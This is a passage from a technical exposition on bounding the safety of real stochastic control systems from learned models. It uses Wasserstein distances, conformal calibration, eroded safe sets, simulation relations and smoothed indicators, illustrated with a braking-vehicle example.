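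Bounding the trajectory error still requires data or assumptions about the real system. One method is to record real runs and repeat each on the model from the same starting state with the same commands. If the error stays within η in all of 300 independent pairs, the probability that it exceeds η is at most about 0.01, with 95% confidence. The Segway argument of Akella, Rosolia and colleagues covers the special case where the boundary mass is zero, so only the trajectory error remains.

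Boundary mass can reverse our view of the two controllers. Suppose both records come from a model, and the real gap may differ from the modelled one by up to 0.15 m. The first controller always stops within 0.15 m of the wall, so its boundary mass is 1 and its perfect record on the model guarantees nothing about its real collision rate. The second always stops farther than that from the wall's position, whether short of it or past it, so its boundary mass is 0 and its real collision rate is exactly 10%. The first may still be the better controller, but we can't tell from the model.

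### The distribution of robustness and its tail

Boundary mass uses only one part of the robustness distribution, the part near zero. Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, study the whole distribution, and summarise it by the mean and by the averages over satisfying and violating runs. If p is the probability of satisfaction and robustness is never exactly zero, these are related by

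E ρ = p · E(ρ | ρ > 0) + (1 − p) · E(ρ | ρ < 0).

The Schlögl system, a chemical network that settles at either a high or a low number of molecules, can have negative mean robustness and still satisfy a formula in almost half its runs. The formula requires the count to reach at least 300 within 10 time units and then stay at or above that level for 15. Robustness averages 169.89 over the runs that satisfy the formula and −239.52 over those that violate it. The mean over all runs is −53.15, and the probability of satisfaction is 0.4552.

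As Bartocci and colleagues observe, a system that hovers around 300 molecules could satisfy the formula equally often. The distribution shows the difference, which matters for transfer because the hovering system would have a large boundary mass, and a small model error could greatly change its satisfaction probability.

The conditional averages don't transfer under a W1 bound, because they depend on which runs count as violations, but the product of each average and its corresponding probability does. For example, the mean of max(−ρ, 0) is the average depth of violation, with satisfying runs counted as 0. The function max(−ρ, 0) has Lipschitz constant at most L, so the basic bound applies to its mean. For the second controller, this mean is 0.05 m, which could come from frequent slight collisions or rare severe ones.

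*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) applies risk measures to the robustness of a random system and focuses on two that describe its worst runs. If we treat −ρ as a loss, the value-at-risk at level 95% is the loss that 95% of runs do not exceed. The conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over the worst 5% of runs. For the first controller, both measures are −0.1 m, which means a margin of 0.1 m. For the second, both are 0.5 m.

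Both measures bound the probability of violation. If the value-at-risk at level 95% is negative, at least 95% of runs have positive robustness and satisfy the formula. If the average robustness of the worst 5% is positive, fewer than 5% of runs violate it, because otherwise the worst 5% would all have robustness of 0 or less. However, a violation rate below 5% does not guarantee a positive average. A positive average can also include violations, as in the worst 20% of the second controller's runs, which have an average robustness of 0.25 m although half of them are collisions.

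The two measures respond differently to model error. Value-at-risk can jump even when W1 is small. At level 90%, the second controller's value-at-risk is −1.0 m, because exactly 90% of its runs stop 1.0 m short. If the real system collides in 10.1% of runs instead of 10%, the value-at-risk rises to 0.5 m, although W1 is only 0.001 × 1.5 = 0.0015 m.

The average robustness of the worst runs is more stable. For the worst share α, it can fall by at most

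L · W1/α.

To see this, take the worst share α of real runs and the model runs paired with them. The average robustness of these model runs is at least the average over the model's own worst share α. Robustness differs within these pairs by at most L · W1/α on average, because the error on this share can't exceed the total error.

In the braking example, the gap averages 0.087 m over the worst 5% of model runs. The allowance for a W1 distance of 0.05 m is 0.05 m / 0.05 = 1 m, which exceeds that average, so this gives no useful bound for the real vehicle. Over the worst 22%, the average is 0.231 m and the allowance is 0.227 m, so the real average is still positive and the real collision probability is below 0.22. The guarantee fails for the worst 21%, so this method recovers the exact worst case under W1, up to rounding.

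If the trajectory error never exceeds 0.05 m, neither measure can rise by more than 0.05 m. In the model, 95% of runs stop at least 0.171 m from the wall, so 95% of real runs stop at least 0.121 m away.

Lindemann and colleagues define their main risk measure with the exact robustness, so it describes the size of the disturbance the system can tolerate. They count every violating run as 0, so this measure doesn't distinguish slight violations from severe ones. In practice they use the recursive robustness instead, and the resulting approximate risk is an upper bound on the exact risk.

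They estimate the approximate risk from sampled trajectories, without restricting the form of the distribution, and use it to choose among four neural-network lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA. This method needs no learned model or transfer bound if the trajectories come from the real system. An estimate from simulated trajectories describes the simulator, so we still need a bound on the simulator's error.

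### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction turns a sample of scores into a guarantee about the next one. It doesn't require knowing the distribution of scores, only that the sampled runs and the next run are independent draws from the same distribution, or at least that every ordering of them is equally likely.

Suppose the fifth-lowest robustness value among 99 real runs is 0.03 m. A new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it ranks among the lowest five is 5% (at most 5% if there are ties). With probability at least 95%, its robustness is therefore at least 0.03 m and it satisfies the formula. This argument doesn't require a model, a Lipschitz constant or a boundary mass. With the second controller, about ten of the 99 runs would be collisions and the fifth-lowest value would almost certainly be −0.5 m, so the method would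 correctly not guarantee safety at the 95% level.

The 95% is an average over the possible calibration samples as well as the new run. Across samples of 99 runs, the true probability varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points if the scores are continuous. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 runs, even if it uses the lowest calibration value.

The same method can calibrate the trajectory error. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for a vehicle avoiding other moving agents. They divide each prediction error by a scale factor, then score each run by its largest scaled error over all times, prediction horizons and agents. A conformal bound on this score gives regions that contain all the agents' positions with a chosen probability, and the vehicle plans its route around those regions. We can apply the method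 to the error between a learned model and the real system to bound P(Δ > η), the second term of Renganathan's bound. If η is the calibrated error at the 95% level, this term is at most 5%, and we can measure the boundary mass on the model.

Calibration fails if the new run comes from a different distribution. This normally happens when an engineer calibrates on the learned model and then runs the real system, and it also happens if traffic or visibility changes after calibration. The robust methods that Rahaman and colleagues build on assume that the new distribution lies within a known distance of the calibration distribution, and enlarge the calibrated bound to account for that distance.

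One such distance, the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, allows two kinds of shift: every score may move by a small amount ε, and a small fraction κ of the probability may move anywhere. The correction follows from

P(real loss > q + ε) ≤ P(model loss > q) + κ.

To keep the left side at or below 5%, we need a q that the model exceeds with probability at most 5% − κ. In the braking example, if ε = 0.05 m and κ = 2%, that probability is 3%. The gap is at least 0.124 m in 97% of model runs, so, ignoring sampling error on the model, it is at least 0.074 m in at least 95% of real runs. If κ is 5% or more, the method gives no finite bound. Renganathan's theorem uses the same division into ε and κ, since most pairs stay within η and a few may differ by any amount. If the trajectory error is at most η in all but a fraction κ of pairs, we can set ε to L · η.

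Other versions limit the shift using an f-divergence, a family that includes total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. These versions all have the same weakness as total variation when a model is slightly wrong everywhere.

Rahaman and colleagues reduce the shift before correcting for it. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, describes how the environment changes. They train a diffusion model, a generative neural network that turns random noise into data, to produce trajectories for each value of this quantity. The planner observes the current value, generates synthetic trajectories, calibrates on them and applies a robust correction for the diffusion model's remaining error. In the ORCA simulator, an earlier method that calibrates on the original training data led to more safety violations than theirs. The correction was still necessary even when the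 synthetic data were close to the real data.

The size of the allowed shift remains an assumption about the real system, because runs of the model contain no information about it. An engineer can test the assumption with paired real runs, but only for the conditions in which they were collected, and with enough of these runs could calibrate directly on their robustness values. The robust version is most useful when real data are scarce or conditions are about to change, which is also when the size of the shift is hardest to justify.

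## Eroded safe sets and tightened specifications

We can also build a bound on the trajectory error into the safety requirement by requiring the learned model to keep a fixed margin from the unsafe set. We check this stricter requirement with an ordinary indicator. If the model satisfies it, the real system satisfies the original requirement.

The eroded safe set consists of the safe states that lie at least a margin ε from the unsafe set. If the trajectory error never exceeds ε and the model's trajectory stays in the eroded safe set, the real trajectory stays in the safe set. To see why, suppose the real state were unsafe at some moment. The model's state at that moment is at most ε away from it, and so within ε of the unsafe set, which means that the model has left the eroded safe set. (At a distance of exactly ε, the answer depends on the boundary. If touching a wall counts as a collision,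 the model must stay more than ε away from it.)

The eroded safe set contains the states with a signed distance of at least ε, so for a single run, staying in this set is the same as having robustness above ε. The advantage of using the eroded set is that engineers can check the stricter requirement with any tool built to verify that a system stays in a set, such as a model checker or a barrier function.

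If the systems are random, we pair their runs by a coupling and suppose that the trajectory error exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Then

P(real run becomes unsafe) ≤ P(model run leaves the eroded safe set) + δ.

A real run can become unsafe only if its partner leaves the eroded safe set or the error exceeds ε, so the probability that it becomes unsafe is at most the sum of the probabilities of these two events.

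### No loss beyond the margin

If the W-infinity distance is at most ε, some coupling keeps every pair of runs within ε of each other, so δ is 0. In the braking example, the bound is the model's probability of a gap at or below 0.05 m, which is 0.0122. This equals the true value and matches the result from the boundary mass on the safe side.

This bound is the tightest possible given only the model's distribution and the W-infinity distance. A vehicle that hits the wall whenever the model stops within 0.05 m of it, and otherwise stops exactly where the model does, is within W-infinity distance 0.05 m of the model and collides with probability 0.0122. The jump in the indicator therefore adds nothing to the bound beyond the effect of the margin, whereas under a W1 bound of the same size the worst-case collision probability was 0.22.

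For whole trajectories, the bound still holds, but the worst case may be physically impossible. It could require a vehicle to jump 0.05 m sideways for a single time step and then jump back.

### Using the margin to cover noise

*Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) uses erosion to turn a stochastic verification problem into a deterministic one. It compares a noisy system with its noise-free version, started in the same state and given the same inputs. If the two stay within r of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, and the noise-free system stays in the safe set eroded by r, then the noisy system is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

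The method depends on a good value for r. Suppose the state is a single number, the dynamics bring any two states closer together by a factor L below 1 at each step, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Over T steps, the result of Liu and colleagues then allows

r = σ · √(2 ln(2T/δ) / (1 − L²)).

With L = 0.8, σ = 2 cm, T = 100 and δ = 0.001, the margin is 16.5 cm. Making δ ten times smaller adds only 1.5 cm, because δ appears inside a logarithm. A worst-case analysis, which assumes that the largest plausible noise always pushes in the same direction, would need 49 cm. (If L exceeds 1, the margin grows exponentially with time.)

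Treating noise as an error can still give a loose bound. A noise-free version of the real braking vehicle always stops 0.45 m from the wall, so it passes the test for any r below 0.45 m. With σ = 0.2 m and a single step, the formula gives a collision probability of at most about 0.16, compared with the true 0.0122. The formula is loose because it covers deviations away from the wall as well as towards it, and allows for every noise distribution with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. If we leave the noise in the model and use the margin only for the 0.05 m of model error, the bound is exact, but we need a tool that can compute probabilities. Liu and colleagues report that their method gives much tighter results than earlier barrier functions for noisy systems when the permitted failure probability is low and the horizon is long.

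### Tightening a temporal formula

To tighten a temporal formula, we first put it in positive form. We move every "not" inwards until it applies only to single predicates (for example, "not always φ" becomes "eventually not φ"), then rewrite those predicates without it, so "not in the obstacle" becomes "in free space". We then shrink every region by ε, so targets get smaller, and obstacles grow because free space shrinks. Without the first step, we might shrink the obstacle in "not in the obstacle", which would make the formula easier to satisfy.

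If the trajectory error is at most ε and the model satisfies a tightened predicate at some moment, the real system satisfies the original predicate at that moment. A true formula built from predicates with "and", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until" stays true when more of its predicates become true. Therefore, if the model run satisfies the tightened formula, the real run satisfies the original one.

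With a margin of 0.05 m, the docking formula becomes

(gap above 0.05) until[0, 4] (gap at most 0.55).

The recorded run satisfies the formula by arriving at 2 seconds with a gap of 0.40 m. Its robustness is 0.20 m, so it satisfies the tightened formula for every margin up to 0.20 m and for no larger margin. In general, when the predicate functions are signed distances, a run satisfies the formula tightened by ε exactly when its recursive robustness is at least ε.

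Tightening therefore has the same weaknesses as the recursion. In the corridor made of two map tiles, eroding each tile by 0.1 m opens a 0.2 m strip between them, so engineers should merge such regions before eroding them.

### Robust indicators

The recursions for satisfaction probabilities contain indicators of regions, and we can tighten these indicators directly. The ε-robust indicator of a region is 1 at a state if every state within ε of it lies in the region, and 0 otherwise. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*, use such indicators to design controllers for several agents with a joint task. They mostly contract the regions, but inflate them where necessary.

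The reach-avoid recursion shows why inflation can be necessary. It uses the indicators of the target G and of S∖G, the safe states outside the target. If we contracted both regions on every side, a strip around the edge of the target would belong to neither, and the recursion would count a model run that passed through it as a failure. But such a run is harmless, because the real system is either in the target already or still safely on its way. Writing S_ε and G_ε for the eroded sets, we therefore use

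V_N(x) = 1_{G_ε}(x),

V_k(x) = 1_{G_ε}(x) + 1_{S_ε∖G_ε}(x) · max over u of E[V_{k+1}(x′) | x, u].

The second region is smaller than S∖G near obstacles and larger near the target. V_k still jumps at the edge of S_ε, but the argument no longer depends on a Lipschitz constant of V_k because it compares the positions of paired runs instead.

### Relations with two tolerances

So far we have assumed a bound on the error over a whole run. Haesaert and Soudjani (2018), in *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, build one from conditions on single steps. They call a set of pairs, each consisting of a model state and a real state, an (ε, δ)-stochastic simulation relation if it meets these conditions:

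- The two starting states form a pair in the relation.
- The outputs of any pair in the relation (the quantities that the formula refers to, such as position) are at most ε apart.
- For every pair in the relation and every action on the model, the real system has an action for which some coupling of the next states gives another pair in the relation with probability at least 1 − δ.

An interface function computes the real action from the model's action and the current states of the model and the real system. The real controller therefore runs a copy of the model alongside the real system and can correct deviations as they appear.

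The two tolerances include the earlier distances as special cases. If ε is 0 and the relation contains only identical states, the third condition limits the total variation distance per step to δ. If δ is 0, related runs never separate by more than ε, as under a W-infinity bound.

Allowing both errors helps when a model's noise level is slightly wrong. In the earlier example, the noise had a standard deviation of 22 cm in the model and 20 cm in reality, and the total variation bound on the difference over ten steps was 0.38. Suppose the next position is the present one plus the action plus noise, and the two systems are coupled so that their noises are always in the ratio 22 to 20. If the real controller corrects the previous deviation at each step, the remaining deviation is normal with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Its magnitude exceeds 6 cm with probability 0.0027 at each step, so with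 ε = 6 cm the difference over ten steps is at most 0.027.

For any event over N steps, such as avoiding all obstacles, the relation gives bounds on both sides:

P(model in A eroded by ε) − γ ≤ P(real system in A) ≤ P(model in A inflated by ε) + γ,

where A is the set of trajectories that satisfy the requirement and γ = 1 − (1 − δ)^N. With δ = 0.002, γ is 0.18 for 100 steps and 0.865 for 1,000. For tasks without a deadline these bounds are useless, since γ tends to 1.

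### Subtracting the error inside the recursion

Haesaert and Soudjani therefore include both errors in the dynamic programming recursion. They translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many modes that changes mode at each step according to which regions the system is in. The formula holds as soon as the automaton reaches an accepting mode. This works for formulas that a finite run can satisfy, such as "avoid the obstacles until you have collected the package", but not for "avoid the obstacles forever", which no finite run can establish.

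Close to the edge of a region, an error of ε makes the automaton's next mode uncertain, because the real system may be on the other side. Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate (2017), in *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement*, dealt with this by letting a model state carry every label found within ε of it, and taking the worst. For a fixed policy, the robust operator turns an estimate V of the satisfaction probability into

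(T V)(x, q) = E[ min over q′ of max(1_F(q′), V(x′, q′)) ] − δ,

with negative results replaced by 0. Here x is the model's state, q the automaton's mode, F the set of accepting modes, and q′ runs over the modes that the automaton could enter if the real output is within ε of the model's next output.

Starting from V = 0 and applying the operator repeatedly gives a lower bound on the probability that the real system satisfies the formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the next states form a pair in the relation. The real automaton then enters one of the modes q′, so its chance of success is at least the minimum over these modes. Counting its chance as 0 in the remaining cases subtracts at most δ, because the minimum never exceeds 1.

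Once a run has reached an accepting mode, the operator subtracts nothing more. Haesaert and Soudjani show for ε = 0 that the total loss is at most δ times the average number of steps until the run is accepted or enters a set of states from which it can never succeed. If that average is 12 steps and δ = 0.002, the loss is at most 0.024, even with no deadline.

Their robot example shows where ε can come from. The robot moves in a square with sides of length 20 and must fetch and deliver a package without hitting an obstacle. It can move by at most 1 per step in each direction, plus noise. The model is a finite grid. The controller corrects the whole deviation from the previous step, so the only remaining error comes from rounding a position to the representative point of its grid cell. This error is at most about 0.42 in one direction and 0.43 in the other, which gives ε = 0.6 and δ = 0. The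 robot completed its task in all six reported simulations, three from each of two starting positions. The guaranteed probability was lower for starts from which the robot had to use a narrow passage. The corrections can also take up more than two-fifths of the robot's largest move.

A second example reduces a three-dimensional car-following model to one dimension, which gives a much larger error of ε = 1.2266, with δ = 0.03. The car has to reach a distance between −2 and 2 and stay there for a few steps. Erosion shrinks this target to between −0.77 and 0.77, making it 61% narrower.

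For several independently moving agents, Wang and colleagues set ε to the largest of the agents' margins and combine the probabilities δ_i into a joint δ = 1 − ∏(1 − δ_i). In their two-agent test, each agent had ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.002, so the joint δ is about 0.004. Twenty agents with the same δ would have a joint δ of 0.039 per step.

### DRS-gatekeeper and its inflated threshold

Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, apply the same idea to the noise instead of the state. Their safety filter, DRS-gatekeeper, runs a fast but unverified policy for as long as possible before switching to a backup policy. At every step, it simulates many runs for each of a range of switching times, with noise drawn from a nominal distribution, and picks the latest time for which failures are rare enough.

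The real noise may differ from the nominal noise by up to β in W-infinity distance. Let H be the smallest distance to the unsafe set during a run, as a function of all the noise in that run, and let L be its Lipschitz constant. (H also checks that the run ends where the backup policy can keep the system safe.) If some real noise leads to H < 0, its nominal partner is at most β away and has H < L · β. Therefore

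P(H < 0 under the real noise) ≤ P(H ≤ L · β under the nominal noise).

The filter counts every simulated run with H ≤ L · β as a failure and uses this count to compute an upper confidence bound on the failure probability. In the racing experiment, L was 2.0 and β was 0.25, so a simulated car that came within 0.5 m of the edge of the six-metre-wide track counted as having left it.

| System | Runs | Safe without DRS-gatekeeper | Safe with DRS-gatekeeper | Cost |
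|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins vehicle (a simple steered vehicle) among obstacles | 25 | 16% | 96% | mean time to goal 7.5 s instead of 6.5 s |
| Formula 1 car, half a lap | 50 | 76% | 92% | mean speed 51.6 m/s instead of 52.5 m/s |
| F-16 jet in a canyon | 50 | 40% | 88% | 21 m higher and 6 m/s slower on average |

All the experiments were simulations. The first row compares DRS-gatekeeper with an earlier version that ignores the shift in the noise, and the other two compare it with the driving or flying policy alone. The improvements are large, but the safety rates don't test the guarantee directly. For the F-16, the permitted failure probability was 5%, and 12% of the flights failed. The guarantee requires a verified backup policy, and Cherenson and colleagues designed the backups for the car and the jet by hand. The guarantee also covers each switching decision separately, so the risk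 over a whole run can be higher. In a test with the Dubins vehicle and β = 0.01, only 80% of the runs were safe and feasible when the permitted failure probability was 10%, and only 12% were when it was 50%.

A strict requirement can also stop a system from completing its task. When the permitted failure probability was 1%, the Dubins vehicle stayed on its backup policy and never reached the goal. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.5 left the share of safe runs at 96% but increased the mean time to the goal from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds.

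### Eroding only some of the constraints

The margin can apply to only part of the specification. Schmid, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures*, control a simulated quadcopter with a twelve-dimensional state. Noise acts on its horizontal position, which should reach a target and avoid walls with the highest possible probability. Its height, speed and tilt evolve without noise and must always stay within limits.

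A controller that plans a few steps ahead keeps the noise-free quantities within their limits. It checks them only at fixed intervals, so Schmid and colleagues erode the limits by η, the most that these quantities can change in between. For dynamics x′ = Ax + Bu, where x′ is now the rate of change, an interval of length h gives

η = (e^(a·h) − 1) · (κ_x + κ_u/a),

where a is the norm of A, κ_x the largest permitted size of x and κ_u the largest size of Bu. With a = 1 per second, κ_x = 10 and κ_u = 5 in matching units, η is 0.15 for checks every 10 milliseconds and 0.015 for checks every millisecond. This margin is cheap because faster checks reduce it almost in proportion.

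Noise in the horizontal position gets no such margin. Instead, dynamic programming maximises the reach-avoid probability directly, and a further adjustment covers the errors of its grid. In one labyrinth, 40% of the flights succeeded. If that is close to the best possible result, a method that surrounds the planned path with a 95% noise margin would find no path. Schmid and colleagues also criticise such methods because the systems they produce are usually much safer than certified, and so give up performance for more safety than was required.

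### Vanishing corridors and targets

A real system may be safe even when its model leaves the eroded safe set. A margin of 0.3 m shrinks a corridor 0.8 m wide to 0.2 m. A margin of 0.4 m leaves only the centre line, and a model with continuous noise has zero probability of staying on it. A round target with a radius of 0.3 m disappears at a margin just above 0.3 m. Liu and colleagues warn that the eroded set can be very small or even empty.

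The loss increases with the number of dimensions. If the margin is a tenth of a ball's radius, erosion leaves 81% of the area in two dimensions but only 28% of the volume in twelve. Simulation relations avoid part of this loss because they measure ε only in the outputs that appear in the formula, which may be just two or three of the twelve dimensions.

If an error of 0.4 m can occur in the corridor, in either direction, no method can certify the corridor from the model alone. But ε is usually the largest error anywhere in the state space, and a robot moving slowly between two walls may never deviate by more than 0.05 m. ε also doesn't distinguish between directions of error. A vehicle that always stops 0.05 m earlier than its model needs no margin, but under W-infinity it gets the same margin as one that stops 0.05 m later. Engineers can remove some of the unnecessary margin by making it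 depend on time, as in the work of Liu and colleagues, or on the place and direction of the error.

### Bounds from both sides

Inflating the safe set by ε, instead of eroding it, shows how conservative the margin could be. If a model run goes deeper than ε into the unsafe set, its real partner is unsafe too. In the braking example, the model's gap is below −0.05 m with probability 0.0030, so the real collision probability lies between 0.0030 and 0.0122. The width of this interval, 0.0092, is the boundary mass.

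With both bounds, an engineer can distinguish a dangerous system from one that the model can't settle. Suppose the permitted collision probability is 0.02. The upper bound is lower than this, so the real vehicle passes. If the permitted probability is 0.002, the lower bound exceeds it and the vehicle fails. A limit of 0.01 lies between the bounds, and the model can't decide. (The real vehicle would fail, but an engineer who knew only the lack of a certificate could not infer this.)

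Haesaert and Soudjani obtain an upper bound on the satisfaction probability for every controller by using an optimistic operator, which takes the best possible mode instead of the worst and adds δ instead of subtracting it. This bound requires the relation to hold in the opposite direction, so that the model can reproduce the real system's behavior. If the bound is below the required probability, no controller for the real system can reach that probability.

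The upper bound is less useful than the lower one for long tasks. The optimistic operator adds δ at every step, even for runs that make no progress, so with δ = 0.002 the bound reaches 1 within 500 steps, whatever the system does. The gap between the bounds then mainly reflects the horizon and is a poor measure of the real loss.

### Where the margin comes from

In several of these examples, both systems are known. Haesaert and Soudjani compute ε and δ for a linear system and a simplified version of it by checking matrix inequalities that cover all related states and all actions. Liu and colleagues need the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and a bound on the noise. When the real system is a machine, these calculations compare two sets of equations and don't account for the difference between the equations and the machine.

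Cherenson and colleagues assume that β is known, and suggest treating it as a tuning parameter when it is unknown. They derive L from the equations where possible and otherwise estimate it from data. In the Dubins experiments, they created the nominal noise by shifting each sample of the true noise by a distance β, so the assumption held by construction. For the racing car and the jet, they set β to fixed values. The results show that the filter works with a reasonable β, but they don't show how to find one for a new machine.

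Samples alone can't establish a W-infinity bound. A real system could match its model in all but one run in a million, and in that run be 10 m away. Data can only support a margin together with a probability of exceeding it. If the largest error in the earlier test with 300 paired runs were 0.05 m, for instance, δ would be about 0.01 and the bound on the collision probability in the braking example about 0.022, with 95% confidence. (With only an average error, such as W1, the margin usually has to be much wider.)

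This estimate covers whole runs under one policy. A simulation relation requires much more, because its conditions must hold for every related pair of states and every action, including those absent from the data. A model trained on data from the middle of a room may be inaccurate near the walls, where the margin matters most.

The choice of margin can also change the error. A controller designed for a tightened specification may take different routes from the one that produced the data and reach states where the model is less accurate. The engineer should therefore fix ε, design the controller, and then record new paired runs with it. If the errors exceed ε too often, the engineer has to increase the margin, redesign the controller, and record another set of runs.

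## Smoothed indicators and the width of the ramp

Erosion works well when the trajectory error has a firm upper limit, but W1 only limits an average. With a W1 bound we can instead replace the indicator of the unsafe set U with a function that falls from 1 to 0 gradually. The simplest one is the ramp of width r:

g_r(x) = max(0, 1 − d(x, U)/r),

where d(x, U) is the distance from x to U, which is 0 inside U. The ramp is 1 on the unsafe set, 1/2 at a distance of r/2, and 0 from a distance of r onwards. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/r, because the distance to a set has constant 1 and taking the maximum with 0 does not increase the constant.

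The ramp lies between two indicators. If U^r is the unsafe set inflated by r, meaning all states within r of U, then at every x

1_U(x) ≤ g_r(x) ≤ 1_{U^r}(x).

The first inequality holds because the ramp equals 1 on U and is never negative elsewhere. The second holds because the ramp never exceeds 1 and is positive only at distances below r, where the indicator of U^r is 1.

Now let P be the distribution on the learned model and Q the distribution on the real system. Taking expectations and applying the basic transfer bound to the ramp gives

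Q(U) ≤ E_Q g_r ≤ E_P g_r + W1/r ≤ P(U^r) + W1/r.

The real probability of a violation is therefore at most the model's probability of coming within r of the unsafe set, plus W1/r. The outcome x can also be a whole run in discrete time, where the distance between two runs is their largest deviation at any time step. Then d(x, U) is the smallest distance to the unsafe set during the run. For an STL formula whose robustness has Lipschitz constant L, we replace the distance with the robustness, and the second term becomes L · W1/r.

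### Choosing the width

A narrow ramp approximates the indicator closely but is steep, so the term W1/r is large. Widening the ramp reduces W1/r but assigns partial violations to many harmless runs. The table shows both effects for the braking vehicle, where W1 is 0.05 m.

| Width r | P(gap at most r) on the model | 0.05/r | Sum | Mean of the ramp on the model | Mean plus 0.05/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
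| 0.05 m | 0.012 | 1.000 | 1.012 | 0.009 | 1.009 |
| 0.10 m | 0.023 | 0.500 | 0.523 | 0.013 | 0.513 |
| 0.24 m | 0.097 | 0.208 | 0.305 | 0.036 | 0.245 |
| 0.343 m | 0.216 | 0.146 | 0.362 | 0.071 | 0.217 |
| 0.50 m | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.159 | 0.259 |

The sum in the fourth column is smallest at a width of about 0.24 m, where it gives an upper bound of about 0.305 on the real collision probability. Markov's inequality and the boundary mass gave the same bound. At a width of 0.05 m, equal to the model error, the ramp approximates the indicator well, but the bound exceeds 1.

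The last column gives the bound from one step earlier in the chain of inequalities, E_P g_r + W1/r. Anyone who can run the model can estimate the mean of the ramp as easily as the probability of the inflated set, so the only reason to take the last step is simplicity. Omitting that step reduces the bound from 0.305 to 0.245 at the same width of 0.24 m, and to 0.217 at the best width.

The simpler form has its uses, because many tools already compute the probability of an inflated set. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, learn a region for each time step that should contain the state of an unknown system. They fit the regions to recorded trajectories, each of which may be perturbed by up to R. Their first theorem gives an upper bound ε̄ on the probability that some perturbation of a new trajectory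 leaves the regions. If the distribution then shifts by at most μ in W1, the probability that a trajectory leaves the regions is at most

ε̄ + μ/R.

This is the ramp bound, with R as the width and the perturbed trajectories as the inflated set. In Pantazis and Chong's simulation of a two-dimensional system over 25 steps, the shift was at most 0.0243, and the observed violation rate stayed below the bound for all three region shapes they tried. But the second term can easily be large. It would be 0.81 with the perturbation size of 0.03 from their first experiment, if both numbers are measured in the same distance. They warn that the term grows for larger shifts unless R is retuned.

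If the model never comes within a margin m of the unsafe set, the first term is zero at any width below m, and the real probability of a violation is at most W1/m. For example, if the model always stops at least 0.5 m from the wall and W1 is 0.05 m, the real collision probability is at most 0.1. This bound shrinks in proportion to W1, which is faster than we can expect when the model's distribution extends right up to the boundary.

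### The square-root rule

Suppose that the signed distance on the model has a probability density of at most C. The probability of a signed distance between 0 and r is then at most C · r, and the ramp, which falls from 1 to 0 over this range, adds at most half of that to the probability of U:

E_P g_r ≤ P(U) + C · r/2.

Together with the transfer bound this gives

Q(U) − P(U) ≤ C · r/2 + W1/r.

The right side is smallest at r = √(2 · W1/C), where the two terms are equal and add up to √(2 · C · W1). A ramp that starts at the boundary and rises inside the unsafe set gives the same limit in the other direction, so

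|Q(U) − P(U)| ≤ √(2 · C · W1).

In *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) use this inequality, which they credit to Ross (2011), to bound how far the coverage of a conformal prediction can fall when the test data come from a new distribution. Only one of the two distributions needs a bounded density, so an engineer can take C from the model and assume nothing about the shape of the real distribution.

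In the braking example the density peaks at about 2 per metre, so the collision probabilities differ by at most √(2 × 1.995 × 0.05), or about 0.447. This bound is looser than any in the table for widths between 0.24 and 0.343 m, because it uses the peak density, which occurs 0.5 m from the wall, and the density near the wall is much lower. The derivation only uses the density within r of the boundary. For r = 0.22 m that density is at most 0.75 per metre, so the difference is at most 0.75 × 0.11 + 0.05/0.22, or about 0.31.

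Because the bound scales with the square root of W1, reducing the model error to a quarter only halves the bound. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.01 with C = 2 per metre, W1 must be at most 0.025 mm. Under W-infinity, an error of up to 5 mm gives the same guarantee, because the boundary mass on each side is then at most 2 × 0.005 = 0.01.

The linear rate disappears because the whole W1 error can fall on the runs nearest the boundary. Suppose the model's gap is uniform between 0 and 1 m, so that C = 1 per metre and the collision probability is 0. If the real vehicle hits the wall whenever the model stops within 0.2 m of it, and otherwise matches the model, then a fifth of the runs move by an average of 0.1 m, and W1 is 0.02 m. The collision probability rises to 0.2, which is exactly √(2 × 1 × 0.02). Moving the runs in a strip of width r changes the probability by C · r but adds only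 C · r²/2 to W1, so for small errors the change in probability is much larger than W1. The example shows that we can't improve the square-root rule without more information.

### Averaging over thresholds

In one dimension, W1 has a simple picture. Let F_P(z) and F_Q(z) be the probabilities of a value of at most z. Then

W1(P, Q) = ∫ |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)| dz,

the area between the two curves. For the braking vehicle, the real curve is the model's curve moved 0.05 m to the left. The horizontal distance between them is 0.05 m at every height from 0 to 1, so the area is 0.05 m.

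At a single threshold z the curves can be far apart while the area stays small, provided that they come together again quickly. But the average difference over a range of thresholds of length w is at most W1/w, which is linear in W1. Over all thresholds between 0 and 0.5 m, the two probabilities differ on average by at most 0.1. (The actual average is about 0.054.)

The ramp is an average of this kind, since

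g_r(x) = (1/r) · ∫ from 0 to r of 1[d(x, U) ≤ t] dt.

At a distance of r/4 from the unsafe set, for instance, the state counts as a violation for three quarters of the thresholds t, so the ramp is 3/4. The mean of the ramp is therefore the probability of coming within a random margin of the unsafe set, where the margin is uniform between 0 and r. If a survey locates the wall only to within 0.24 m, and every position in that range is equally likely and independent of the vehicle's braking, the mean of the ramp is the actual collision probability, and the basic bound applies to it without any loss from the indicator.

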